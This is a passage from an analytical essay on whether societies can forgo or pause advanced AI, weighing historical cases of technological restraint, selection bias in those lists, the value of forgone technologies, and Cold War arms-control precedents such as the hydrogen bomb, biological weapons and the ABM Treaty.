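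Harrison is right about the oldest technologies. If nobody could have refused fire, its spread is not evidence about how refusals turn out. But his comparison class may be biased, because he chose his six cases knowing how they had ended and looked for protests that might have made a difference. One commenter thought AI was more like the railways, and Harrison agreed that they could make an interesting case study. Railways spread across most of the world despite early opposition, so including them would have made restraint look less successful.

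Bleek's nuclear list includes the states that got the bomb as well as those that stopped, so it shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Of the states that at least explored nuclear weapons, 68 per cent never acquired them. Of those that launched a programme, about 41 per cent never did. The lower figure is the better comparison for AI, though it describes only one kind of weapon.

Whether any counterexample exists can also depend on how "general-purpose technology" is defined. *Economic Transformations* doesn't include nuclear energy among its 24 general-purpose technologies, but the economist Vernon Ruttan includes it among six he discusses in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006). By Ruttan's classification, Germany has given up generating power with a general-purpose technology.

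Few cases closely resemble AI, so an estimate based only on them would be imprecise. If people had held back in three of five such cases, the best estimate of the rate would be 60 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. Adding less similar cases would narrow the interval but make the estimate less relevant to AI. Since neither choice is clearly correct, the analyst should at least decide which cases to include before looking at the outcomes, and then report whether another reasonable set of cases would have changed the result.

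### Unfinished cases

Many of the best examples of restraint are ongoing and could end soon. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. A list compiled in 2022 would have recorded this as ongoing restraint, but a year later it would have been recorded as a 45-year delay. Italy's rejection of nuclear power may also soon turn out to be a delay, and some states that halted nuclear weapons work later resumed it.

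Kelly left out bans that were still in force, which makes restraint look briefer than it is. Suppose governments start ten bans at the same time. Four end after 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, and the other six are still in force after 30. The completed bans lasted a little over nine years on average, but six of the ten have lasted more than three times as long.

A list of technologies that people are holding back today has the opposite bias. Suppose that every year governments start one ban that lasts a year and one that lasts fifty. At any moment, one short ban and fifty long ones are in force. A survey of current bans would find that 98 per cent are long, even though half of the bans that governments start are short.

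Medical researchers face this problem whenever some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They record each survivor as having lived *at least* a certain number of years and estimate the proportion of patients who survive to each point in time. A historian could treat bans the same way. They would record the six unfinished bans in the example as lasting "at least 30 years" and estimate a 60 per cent chance that a ban lasts 30 years.

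Unfinished cases are much less of a problem for a short pause than for a permanent ban. Germany shut its last reactors more than three years ago, so the shutdown has already outlasted a three-year pause. It would still be a precedent for such a pause if a future government reopened the question. A permanent ban can never be counted as complete, because someone could always break it later.

### What an unbiased study would need

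A researcher who wanted to measure the rate of restraint would have to choose the list of technologies without looking at what happened to them. Old forecasts are one possible source. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Patent records or military research plans from a given year could also work. Each source has gaps (forecasters, for example, may ignore technologies that already seem taboo), but nobody could add a case because its outcome suited their argument.

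*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which argues among other things that people might slow AI on purpose, mostly cites isolated cases, such as Mesoamerican societies that never adopted the wheel. But it also notes that Venezuela, Canada and Libya, three of the ten countries with the most oil, produce less than half as much relative to their reserves as the leading producers do. The list of ten can be drawn up from reserves alone, so three in ten is a real rate. It doesn't measure how often countries hold back out of caution, however, because the paper attributes the low production to political decisions and instability.

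Researchers would next code the cases, sorting each into categories by written rules. One group of coders would judge from documents of the time whether each technology was feasible, how much its backers expected to gain and how dangerous it seemed. These coders should not know whether anyone built the technology, or they might decide that an unbuilt one must have been worthless. Hiding the outcome would be hard for nuclear power, which every coder knows exists, but easier for an obscure radar or pesticide with the names removed. A second group would then record what happened to each technology, for how long and why.

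No published study seems to meet these conditions for technologies in general. The study closest in method compares how cautiously Europe and the United States regulate risks. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks and drew 100 of them at random. For each one, they coded which side had the stricter rules in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average across the 100 risks, but some sign of a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990.

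That result shows that famous cases can mislead. Anyone who thought only of genetically modified crops would have expected Europe to be much more cautious than the United States. *The Reality of Precaution*, a later book from the same project, combines the numbers with case studies and concludes that both sides apply precaution selectively, to particular risks. David Vogel, who concentrated on prominent disputes in *The Politics of Precaution*, saw a clearer shift towards European strictness. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) agrees with him that the two books together help to set an agenda for research. Hammitt and his colleagues' method would suit a study of restraint well, but their results do not give a rate of restraint, because they compared how strict the rules were, not whether anyone gave up a technology.

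Two studies from 2026 come closer in subject. *The Law of Stop* (2026) takes a fixed list of 1,213 AI incidents and codes whether somebody could have stopped the system. It classes none as impossible to stop even in principle. The list is large, but it contains only incidents, so it leaves out systems that caused no trouble and systems that nobody built. "Feasible in principle" is also a low standard if every case meets it.

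In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied AI systems that organisations had abandoned. They searched a public database of AI controversies with 2,109 entries and found 91 such systems. Ethical concerns contributed to the decision in 81 of the 91 cases, and organisations had deployed 77 of the systems before abandoning them. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI, who reported 12 abandoned systems. The most common factors in these cases were development problems, such as poor data and inadequate performance.

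The survey was small, with 28 usable responses from people recruited through professional networks. But we would expect selection to produce this contrast. Systems that discriminate against people enter the database because journalists and campaigners report them, while systems that fail unnoticed for lack of data do not. A list compiled from public controversies will therefore exaggerate the role of ethics, and Grace, Harrison and AI Impacts all relied heavily on such controversies.

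Neither source gives a rate of abandonment. The 91 systems are about 4 per cent of the database, and the 12 are 30 per cent of the 40 systems that survey respondents described. Both percentages depend on how the researchers collected the cases, because the database consists of controversies and the survey asked separately for systems that organisations abandoned and systems they continued.

### What survives the objection

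The possibility argument survives intact, because it needs only one sound case, such as Germany's reactors.

The frequency argument fails as a claim about how often technologies are forgone or abandoned. Maas's weaker version, which compares the record with what people predicted, is more convincing because the forecasters of nuclear proliferation made their predictions before they knew the outcome. It would be stronger if he had collected forecasts about many technologies, not only one that was conspicuously wrong.

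Selection bias weakens the causal argument, but the argument can be repaired. If compilers look only at cases of restraint, they can't tell whether the conditions they find there were also present where people went ahead. The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave a well-known warning about this in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan and inferred that repressing labour helped countries to grow. When Geddes looked at a broader range of developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared.

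Korzekwa's point about memorable accidents could have the same weakness. Airline crashes and chemical plant explosions have killed many people without ending either industry, so an accident doesn't guarantee restraint, though it may make it more likely. To find out, AI Impacts would have to study technologies that went ahead after an accident as closely as it studied nuclear power. A dozen well-chosen cases like these would improve the causal argument more than another hundred examples of restraint.

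## Whether the forgone technologies were worth much

A sceptic can accept every well-documented case on the lists and still argue that the people involved gave up very little, either because something else did nearly the same job or because most of the benefit would have gone to others. When Germany shut down its reactors, for example, it could still burn coal and gas and build wind farms. If AI offers its developers gains they can't get any other way, these cases are weak evidence about whether anyone would give it up.

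### Mechanize's argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) develop this objection at length in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI. Its stated aim at launch was "the full automation of the economy" (quoted in *You Better Mechanize*). They have a commercial interest in persuading people that this automation is inevitable, and their essay ends with a job advertisement, but their argument still deserves an answer.

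Barnett and his co-founders begin with inventions that several people made independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. If Bell had held back, the world would still have had the telephone. They infer that people discover technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose, because each technology becomes available when its prerequisites are in place.

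They argue that nuclear power, an obvious counterexample, was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams also produce electricity at a similar price. In their view, a proper test would be a technology that does something nothing else can, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. They conclude that prevention fails whenever a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They expect AI to offer such advantages because machines could in principle do any job, so a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind.

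Barnett and colleagues call human cloning a genuine counterexample. They discount it because clones would take decades or even centuries to give a country any competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. The danger to the offspring is a better reason to discount it, but for either reason, cloning provides little evidence about AI.

The logic of this argument is sound. A forgone technology is good evidence about AI only if the people who gave it up expected a large gain, expected it soon, and had no other way to get it. AI Impacts' rule for its register requires only substantial value and doesn't mention substitutes.

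The history is less convincing as evidence that people who hold a valuable technology can't resist using it. Catholic monarchies censored printers, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. All three efforts failed, but these governments were trying to control what other people did with the technology, not to go without it themselves. Their failures suggest that an AI ban would be hard to enforce on unwilling parties.

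Even nuclear weapons are a mixed case, since by Bleek's count 22 of the 31 states that at least explored them have none. The founders of Mechanize could answer that their claim is about humanity as a whole, which did get the bomb. But on that reading, a single state building the bomb is enough to make the claim true, and their case depends on competition between states at least as much as on the value of the weapon.

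Barnett and his co-founders also concede that "delaying or regulating" such a technology may be possible, and rule out only forgoing it entirely. An advocate of a three-year pause could agree with that and still disagree with them about whether delay is desirable. They think it isn't, because automation could bring medical cures and great wealth sooner.

### How AI Impacts valued its three cases

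To see whether anything on the lists meets Mechanize's test, we need to know how much the forgone technologies were worth. Only AI Impacts tried to estimate this in detail, and Jeffrey Heninger did the calculations.

His largest figure is for geoengineering. In AI Impacts' study, he estimates that it would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and avoid $1–10 trillion a year in climate damage worldwide by mid-century. He allows up to about $100 billion a year for side effects, such as lower solar power output and possibly smaller harvests.

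Heninger's estimate for a single large country is much lower, at a net gain from geoengineering of about $10 billion a year. He infers this from the fact that some large countries already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on climate policy and believe that it gains them tens of billions more. The summary of the same study gives a higher figure, "at least tens of billions".

A gain of $10 billion is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global benefit, which seems low for a large country. If a country suffered a tenth of the world's climate damage, avoiding all of its share would be worth $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Part of the gap arises because Heninger compares the gains from present policies with damage in the middle of the century. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed the technology, since the particles would take effect within months or years and warming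 is not yet very expensive. A government could wait for decades and still deploy it, so its restraint today is weak evidence of what it would do in an emergency.

Smaller actors have even less reason to go ahead with geoengineering. Some coastal cities could lose more to flooding than geoengineering would cost, but they can build levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies earn $10–25 billion a year, and a few have spent billions on green investments, so one of them might be able to afford a programme. But the company would risk losing access to important markets, and Heninger judges the net gain marginal.

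The American estimate for nuclear power in AI Impacts' study assumes that a fifth of the country's electricity moves from coal to reactors under better regulation. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so a fifth is 800 million. Saving $20 on each would come to $16 billion a year, about 4 per cent of what Americans spend on electricity. Replacing the coal would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution and $30 billion in climate damage each year.

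Heninger's $16 billion figure has two problems as a measure of temptation. First, it assumes replacing every coal plant in the country, since by his own figures coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity in 2022. The direct saving compared with gas is marginal. Second, no utility could have collected the $16 billion, because it depended on rules that only the government could change. The cleaner air would have been worth more than the cheaper electricity, but utilities aren't paid for preventing deaths.

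The German figures are firmer because they concern reactors that existed. Heninger cites work by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha on the closure of about half of Germany's nuclear plants. The closures added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Less waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth only $0.2 billion a year. The added operating cost was well under 0.1 per cent of Germany's national income. For Italy, Heninger cites only a claim by a government that wanted new reactors that going without them had cost more than €50 billion in total.

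The challenge trial estimate starts from the cost of the covid pandemic to the United States, which the Institute for Progress put at $10–22 trillion. AI Impacts spreads this evenly over 25 months. Ending the pandemic two months earlier would then have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion, which Heninger multiplies by four for a rough world figure. The more speculative plan would skip the preparation and end the pandemic six months earlier, tripling the savings.

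Other researchers have also estimated large benefits. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimates the time saved at one to eight months and the gain at 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. The top of each range is eight times the bottom, so the estimated gain depends almost entirely on the number of months saved. AI Impacts used two methods to estimate American deaths. Spreading the deaths evenly gives about 100,000 lives saved in two months, while comparing death rates before and after the vaccine gives about 20,000. Heninger thinks both are underestimates, but even saving two months would have required preparations that nobody had made.

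A vaccine maker could have captured only a small part of this value. Pfizer and Moderna each earned tens of billions of dollars from their vaccines, and Heninger thinks a two-month lead would probably have brought either company billions in extra profit. Korzekwa doubts they could have captured the value of an earlier vaccine, because demand was not changing that quickly.

| Case | Total value, as AI Impacts estimates it | Gain to one decider | Best substitute |
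|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country | Levees, emission cuts, or waiting |
| American nuclear power in place of coal | $16 billion a year, plus $30 billion in climate damage and 20,000 lives | Unclear for a utility | Natural gas |
| Covid challenge trials | Trillions of dollars, once | Perhaps billions for a vaccine maker | Ordinary trials |

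### From social value to private temptation

In his summary for AI Impacts, Korzekwa concedes that the temptation could have been closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion, depending on who could capture the value. He calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

His doubt is easier to assess if we separate three quantities. Total value is what a technology is worth to everyone. Capturable value is the part that goes to the actor who decides whether to pursue it. The advantage over the best substitute is how much more that actor would gain from the technology than from the next best option. Suppose a householder could pay for a wall that protects a whole street from floods. The wall's total value is the damage it prevents to every house, but its capturable value is only the damage it prevents to the householder's own. If a cheap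 pump would keep that house dry, the wall offers the householder little advantage over the pump.

We can put these together in a formula. Let *B* be the total benefit, *s* the decider's share, *c* the cost of going ahead, *a* what the best substitute would give the decider after its own costs, *q* the chance of a penalty and *L* the size of that penalty. The temptation *t* is then

*t* = *sB* − *c* − *a* − *qL*.

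In this example, a geoengineering programme would benefit the world by $1 trillion a year and cost $5 billion a year to run. The figures that follow are invented. A medium-sized country would receive 3 per cent of the benefit, and a large one 20 per cent. Dikes and other measures would give each country 60 per cent of what it would receive from geoengineering. Each country also faces a 10 per cent chance of sanctions that would cost it $50 billion.

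| $ billion a year | Medium-sized country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the benefit | 30 | 200 |
| Cost of the programme | −5 | −5 |
| Value of the substitute | −18 | −120 |
| Expected penalty | −5 | −5 |
| Temptation | 2 | 70 |

The medium-sized country would gain only $2 billion from a programme worth $1 trillion to the world, so a modest worry about side effects or a slightly greater chance of sanctions would be enough to deter the country. A list that recorded the full $1 trillion would make the country's restraint look far more impressive than it was, because the country would be giving up only 0.2 per cent of that amount.

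The large country's share is less than seven times as big, but its temptation is 35 times as big, because the running cost and expected penalty stay the same. If such a country held back for decades while warming did serious damage, that would be much better evidence of restraint. Heninger also thinks large countries are the most likely to pursue geoengineering.

This formula can also understate the temptation if we count only money. Korzekwa points out that some public bodies exist to produce benefits such as better health, and that governments already pay for solar panels and research on obesity. Faster vaccine trials would have tempted an official who wanted to save lives, even if the official earned nothing from them. We should therefore count whatever decision-makers care about, which could include lives saved, votes or prestige, though these are harder to estimate than profit.

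### AI by the same measure

AI companies can capture much more of the value of their technology than the actors in AI Impacts' studies could. Korzekwa expected this in 2023, shortly after Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. He estimated annual funding for AI at around $100 billion, less than he thought geoengineering might be worth to the world.

Spending is now far higher. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77 per cent on 2025. That is more than seven times Korzekwa's figure. The comparison is rough because the $725 billion includes ordinary cloud computing and leaves out other companies, but the planned spending shows how much the four firms are prepared to risk on future demand.

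Customers also already pay a lot for AI. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September, Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so it can mislead when sales change quickly, and it isn't profit. But if both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is more than the whole field received in funding when Korzekwa wrote.

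The vaccine makers also had revenues of tens of billions of dollars, but they could earn most of that with ordinary trials. An AI company that paused could likewise keep selling its present models, so it would lose only the extra income from better ones. Nobody can measure that income in advance, but the planned investment suggests that executives expect it to be very large.

The length of the pause also matters. Suppose advanced AI would earn its developers $1 trillion a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, those earnings are worth $20 trillion today. A permanent ban would cost the developers all of it, while a three-year pause would cost them about 14 per cent (1 − 1/1.05<sup>3</sup>), or $2.7 trillion. This assumes that the same earnings are still available afterwards and no competitor has taken them. Even $2.7 trillion is far more than anyone gave up in the cases that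 AI Impacts studied.

The expected penalty for AI, by contrast, is very small, because American companies can train frontier models without anyone's permission. But a government can raise it by law. If going ahead were worth $70 billion to a company and inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $140 billion to deter the company. A fine that large might bankrupt it, so prison sentences or the loss of its chips might be more credible. Disgrace, which Korzekwa thinks Pfizer would have faced for an unauthorised challenge trial, is also a penalty, though no court imposes it.

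Mechanize's founders are therefore right that AI is harder to give up than the technologies AI Impacts studied. Their claim that nothing else could give people most of the same benefits is less certain.

### Who decides what counts as decisive

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) objects that Mechanize's position can't be tested. Its founders first claim that technologies appear soon after they become possible, then narrow this to technologies with overwhelming advantages. Drago complains that they can then dismiss any technology people didn't develop as lacking such an advantage. He has a commercial interest, since his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI models intended to serve individual users.

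Drago's complaint is fair if we judge a technology's importance only after seeing what happened to it. But Barnett and colleagues give two criteria that could be applied beforehand: whether a substitute works about as well at a similar price, and how soon the advantage would arrive. An analyst in 1970 could have applied them to nuclear power, using the fuel prices and forecasts of the time, and predicted which countries would give it up. Barnett and colleagues don't do this for any of their examples, so Drago has found a fixable fault in their evidence.

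One of Drago's historical cases is Mesoamerica, where people put wheels on toys but did not use carts. The usual explanation is that they lacked suitable animals, but Drago rejects it because people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows themselves. If he is right, a useful technology can remain unused for centuries, which counts against the view that every society develops much the same things in the same order. The case does little to support restraint, because there is no sign that anyone rejected carts as dangerous.

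Drago's best reply is that people can create substitutes. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute, but governments and investors supported renewable energy before it could compete, and its costs fell as producers gained experience. Renewables now supply about a third of the world's electricity, though Drago claims close to half. In the formula, a better substitute raises *a*, the value of the alternative, which reduces the temptation to use the harmful technology.

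He wants to do the same for AI by developing tools that help people work instead of replacing them. He proposes personal models that each user controls, powerful systems for narrow scientific problems, and cheap models that small groups can run on their own hardware. If such tools gave customers most of what they wanted, fewer would pay for systems that can do a whole job alone. Barnett and colleagues expect the opposite. In their example, a vacuum cleaner needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no human help.

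Nobody has tested which of them is right over the long run, and the history of renewable energy suggests that a substitute can take decades to become competitive. Drago thinks AI leaves much less time, because workers who lose their income can no longer buy the tools that would keep them employed. His plan to spread AI widely could also make a pause harder to enforce, since inspectors would have to monitor many more computers. The plan aims to change what people build, so it would not reassure someone who thinks all very capable AI is dangerous.

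### Contingency

Another reply to Mechanize is that history depends on particular decisions. Drago mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. If his judgement may have prevented a nuclear war, it is hard to believe that physics and economics had determined the future of civilisation. Similar inventions can also have very different effects. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it suited a script with thousands of characters less well than a short alphabet.

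Petrov's decision counters the claim that our choices make no difference, but it doesn't show that anyone can prevent a technology, because it concerned the use of weapons that both sides had already built. One person's refusal also achieves less when others invent the same thing independently, as Bell and Gray did. A single person has the most influence over a technology when few others can build it.

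*Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that economic pressures shape societies but argues that how the changes happen still matters. It says Britain was bound to lose its empire eventually, but Canada became independent gradually, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died. Mechanize's founders compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and the essay replies that ice can stay on a mountain for a very long time. This is a good argument for choosing the timing and conditions of advanced AI carefully, but it doesn't refute the claim that someone will eventually build it. The author does not want the United States to stop alone.

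Jan Kulveit argues that humanity may become better at acting together, and that a civilisation with clear intentions could choose among technologies. Past failures would then be a poor guide to the future. However, a pause in the next few years would require better coordination by then, and an upward trend over centuries wouldn't guarantee that.

### A machine that kills its maker

The discussion so far assumes that advanced AI would benefit its builders. That assumption fails if the system would probably kill them, as in Grace's comparison with the caviar machine. She also compares avoiding such a system to not eating sand, which almost everyone manages without a treaty because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Where the danger is obvious, people may need no coordination beyond good information.

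Whether this applies depends on the odds. Suppose a developer would gain *V* if the system turns out to be safe and lose *D* if it kills everyone, with probability *p*. Building it is a bad bet when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*V*.

In 2022 Grace wrote that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10 per cent. At 10 per cent, a developer should hold back if dying would be more than nine times as bad as success would be good, and at 5 per cent, if it would be more than nineteen times as bad. Many people would refuse such a bet on their own lives, but some would accept it for a chance at enormous wealth or scientific fame.

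A few developers might think that waiting is the greater personal risk. Grace notes that some people hope advanced AI will give them a very long life, so a delay could mean dying just before it arrives. A developer who thinks this way counts AI's cures as a private benefit but may give little weight to everyone else's deaths.

Her reply therefore answers anyone who accepts that AI is likely to be fatal but says it is too valuable to resist. It won't persuade a developer who thinks the danger is small. At a 1 per cent risk, self-interest alone would give that developer a reason to stop only if dying were more than 99 times as bad as success would be good.

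## Whether rivals were competing for them

A developer who pauses may lose future income and also let a competitor take the lead. Few of the listed technologies carried that second risk. When Italy closed its reactors, France gained a customer for its electricity but no strategic advantage. No country has gained a lead over another through human cloning. Vaccine makers do compete, but ethics boards held all of them to much the same standards. A sceptic can therefore argue that these cases show how people behave when they have no rivals to race, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are racing each other, as are the United States and China.

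This objection applies even to technologies of little value in themselves, since a state may build a weapon it has little use for out of fear of being the only one without it. Dafoe's argument that competition weeds out societies that fall behind applies most strongly here. Sweden gave up pursuing nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union across the Baltic, but its case is a weaker test because it had never hoped to match the Soviet arsenal. The two Cold War superpowers are better tests, because they considered giving up hydrogen bombs, biological weapons and missile defences while each knew that the other could build them.

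### When cheating pays

Suppose two rivals have agreed to hold back, and one of them considers carrying on in secret. Compared with keeping its word, it gains *g* if the other side does not find out and loses *c* if it does. If the chance of detection is *q*, the expected gain from cheating is

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qc*.

Cheating is a losing bet, and restraint holds, when

*q* > *g* / (*g* + *c*).

If the secret project would bring a gain of 9 when undetected and a loss of 1 when exposed, the chance of detection has to exceed 90 per cent for cheating to bring a loss on average. Inspectors who catch four cheats in five would not be good enough, because cheating would still bring an average gain of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. If the gain is only 1 and the loss is still 1, the chance of detection only has to exceed 50 per cent, and the same inspectors would leave the cheat with an average loss of 0.6.

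A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection. With a gain of 9 and a penalty of 81, inspectors need to catch only one cheat in ten. But a superpower is hard to punish, and the usual penalty for breaking an arms agreement is that the other side stops observing it too.

If each side thinks that the technology would harm its owner, *g* is negative and neither side needs inspectors. A state that expects to lose 2 by building a weapon would still expect to lose 2 if it were sure of keeping the weapon secret. Each side's choice depends on its own beliefs, so a government convinced that a machine would kill everyone has no reason to build one, but it still has a reason to watch a rival who disagrees.

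### When the rival is already building

The calculation so far assumes that the other side keeps its word. Grace compares simple games in which it may not. In her arms race, a player loses 1 by building, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. In another version, any building also carries a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose 10.

| Your choice | Arms race, rival holds back | Arms race, rival builds | 50% risk, rival holds back | 50% risk, rival builds |
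|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 | −1 | −1 | −6 |

In a plain arms race, each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. When building also risks catastrophe, each side does best by doing the same as its rival, so two sides that trust each other can both stop even if there is no penalty for cheating. Inspection would still help by giving each side a reason to believe the other had stopped.

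With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the risk is below 45 per cent, never build if it is above 90 per cent, and copy the rival in between. Grace stresses that her numbers are made up and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the price of a research project. If the loss from the catastrophe is 100 instead of 10, the lower limit falls from 45 to about 8 per cent, but the upper limit stays at 90. If the rival is going to build anyway, most of the danger exists whatever the player does, and holding back only gives up the prize.

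Fear of a rival can therefore push a government to build something it thinks is quite likely to end in disaster. Grace accepts this but doubts that AI developers are in that position. In a more detailed model, she lets each side divide its effort between speed and safety, and assumes that half of one side's safety work also protects the other. If an unsafe system has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety, the other side still does best to put all its effort into safety and let the rival win. She calls the model flawed, and its result would not hold if the rival ignored the safety research. But it does show that racing is not always the prudent response to a rival who races.

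### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. The US Atomic Energy Commission then asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it without a dissenting vote, although its members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

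Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi preferred to invite other nations to join in a pledge to renounce it. They thought that American instruments would very probably detect a rival's test "even without control machinery", and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to punish anyone who broke the pledge.

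The Commission split three to two. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), the memorandum that chairman David Lilienthal sent to President Truman, all five commissioners accepted that the Russians could probably build the weapon about as fast as the Americans, who would need at least three years. They also agreed that the United States would be able to detect the first Soviet test. Lilienthal opposed the project because he thought hydrogen bombs would add little to the damage that atomic bombs could already do. Gordon Dean replied that renouncing them would hand the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly". He and Lewis Strauss wanted to sound out Moscow secretly about international controls, and to go ahead with the project if that failed.

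In the terms of the model, the commissioners agreed about *q* and disagreed about *g*, so better monitoring might have changed few minds. Their agreement on detection also offered limited reassurance, because a test comes near the end of development. A state that waited to detect a Soviet explosion would already be behind, and the commissioners disagreed about how much that would matter.

Truman met Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence on 31 January 1950, three months after the scientists had given their advice. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and they said yes. The meeting took seven minutes by Lilienthal's watch, and Truman had already decided, according to Oxford University Press's blog. Publicly he said only that work would continue, but in early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, as The New York Review of Books recounts.

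The Soviet programme did not depend on Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading physicists, had joined it in 1948. The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb with some thermonuclear fuel in August 1953, and one comparable to the American design in November 1955. Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

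Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right and that the United States could have waited without serious danger. American progress with ordinary atomic bombs supports him. In November 1952 the United States tested a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so it had a substitute for the hydrogen bomb that could destroy most of a large city.

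York may well be right about the military balance, but Truman acted on what he feared in 1950. No one proposed Fermi and Rabi's pledge to Moscow, so we also can't know whether Stalin would have signed or kept it. This case, which none of the four lists counts as a failure, strongly supports the sceptic. The US government had expert advice to hold back, several years to spare and a large arsenal, yet the mere possibility of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was enough to decide the matter.

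### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War and had factories, stockpiles and a large research centre in Maryland. It destroyed the stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research.

In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, American forces had found that aircraft could spread germs over thousands of square kilometres. But *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker's history of Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, shows that the president's advisers saw little use for them. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap enough to give a poor country a weapon of mass destruction. By perfecting them, the United States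 risked showing weaker states how to threaten it, so it had reason to think that the technology would harm its own security.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to every state that joined, including the Soviet Union. The treaty provided for no inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

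Soviet leaders signed the convention and then expanded their programme, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas recount in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). From about 1973 the government built up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had strong suspicions but little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Some Soviet officials had apparently believed all along that the Americans were cheating too.

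Suppose outsiders had a 5 per cent chance each year of obtaining proof. Their chance of obtaining it would be about 56 per cent over the sixteen years from 1973 to Pasechnik's defection, but only 14 per cent over a three-year pause. A short pause gives a cheat less time to benefit, but it also gives inspectors less time to find out, so monitoring has to work from the start. The penalty was also slight, since Western governments mostly pressed Moscow in private when the proof came.

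The American renunciation has lasted more than half a century, including a period when the country's main rival was secretly racing ahead. It is a counterexample to the claim that states always match their competitors, but only for a weapon that American leaders thought they were better off without. Soviet leaders disagreed, and a treaty without inspections did not stop them. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if one government regards advanced AI as a danger to itself and the other regards it as a prize.

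### Missile defence

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they reduced the limit to one site each. The treaty permitted research but banned nationwide missile defences.

Each side had a reason not to build a missile defence. A defence that could stop most missiles would let its owner strike first and survive the reply, so the rival would build more missiles to get through. Extra warheads were cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, so a government that built a shield might spend heavily and be no safer. Each side could also detect the other's defences fairly easily, because the radars were enormous, took years to build and were visible to satellites. The two governments also agreed not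 to interfere with each other's means of observation.

This system caught a violation in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in a place where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach for years, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. The treaty survived, partly because the Americans found the radar before it could contribute to a national defence.

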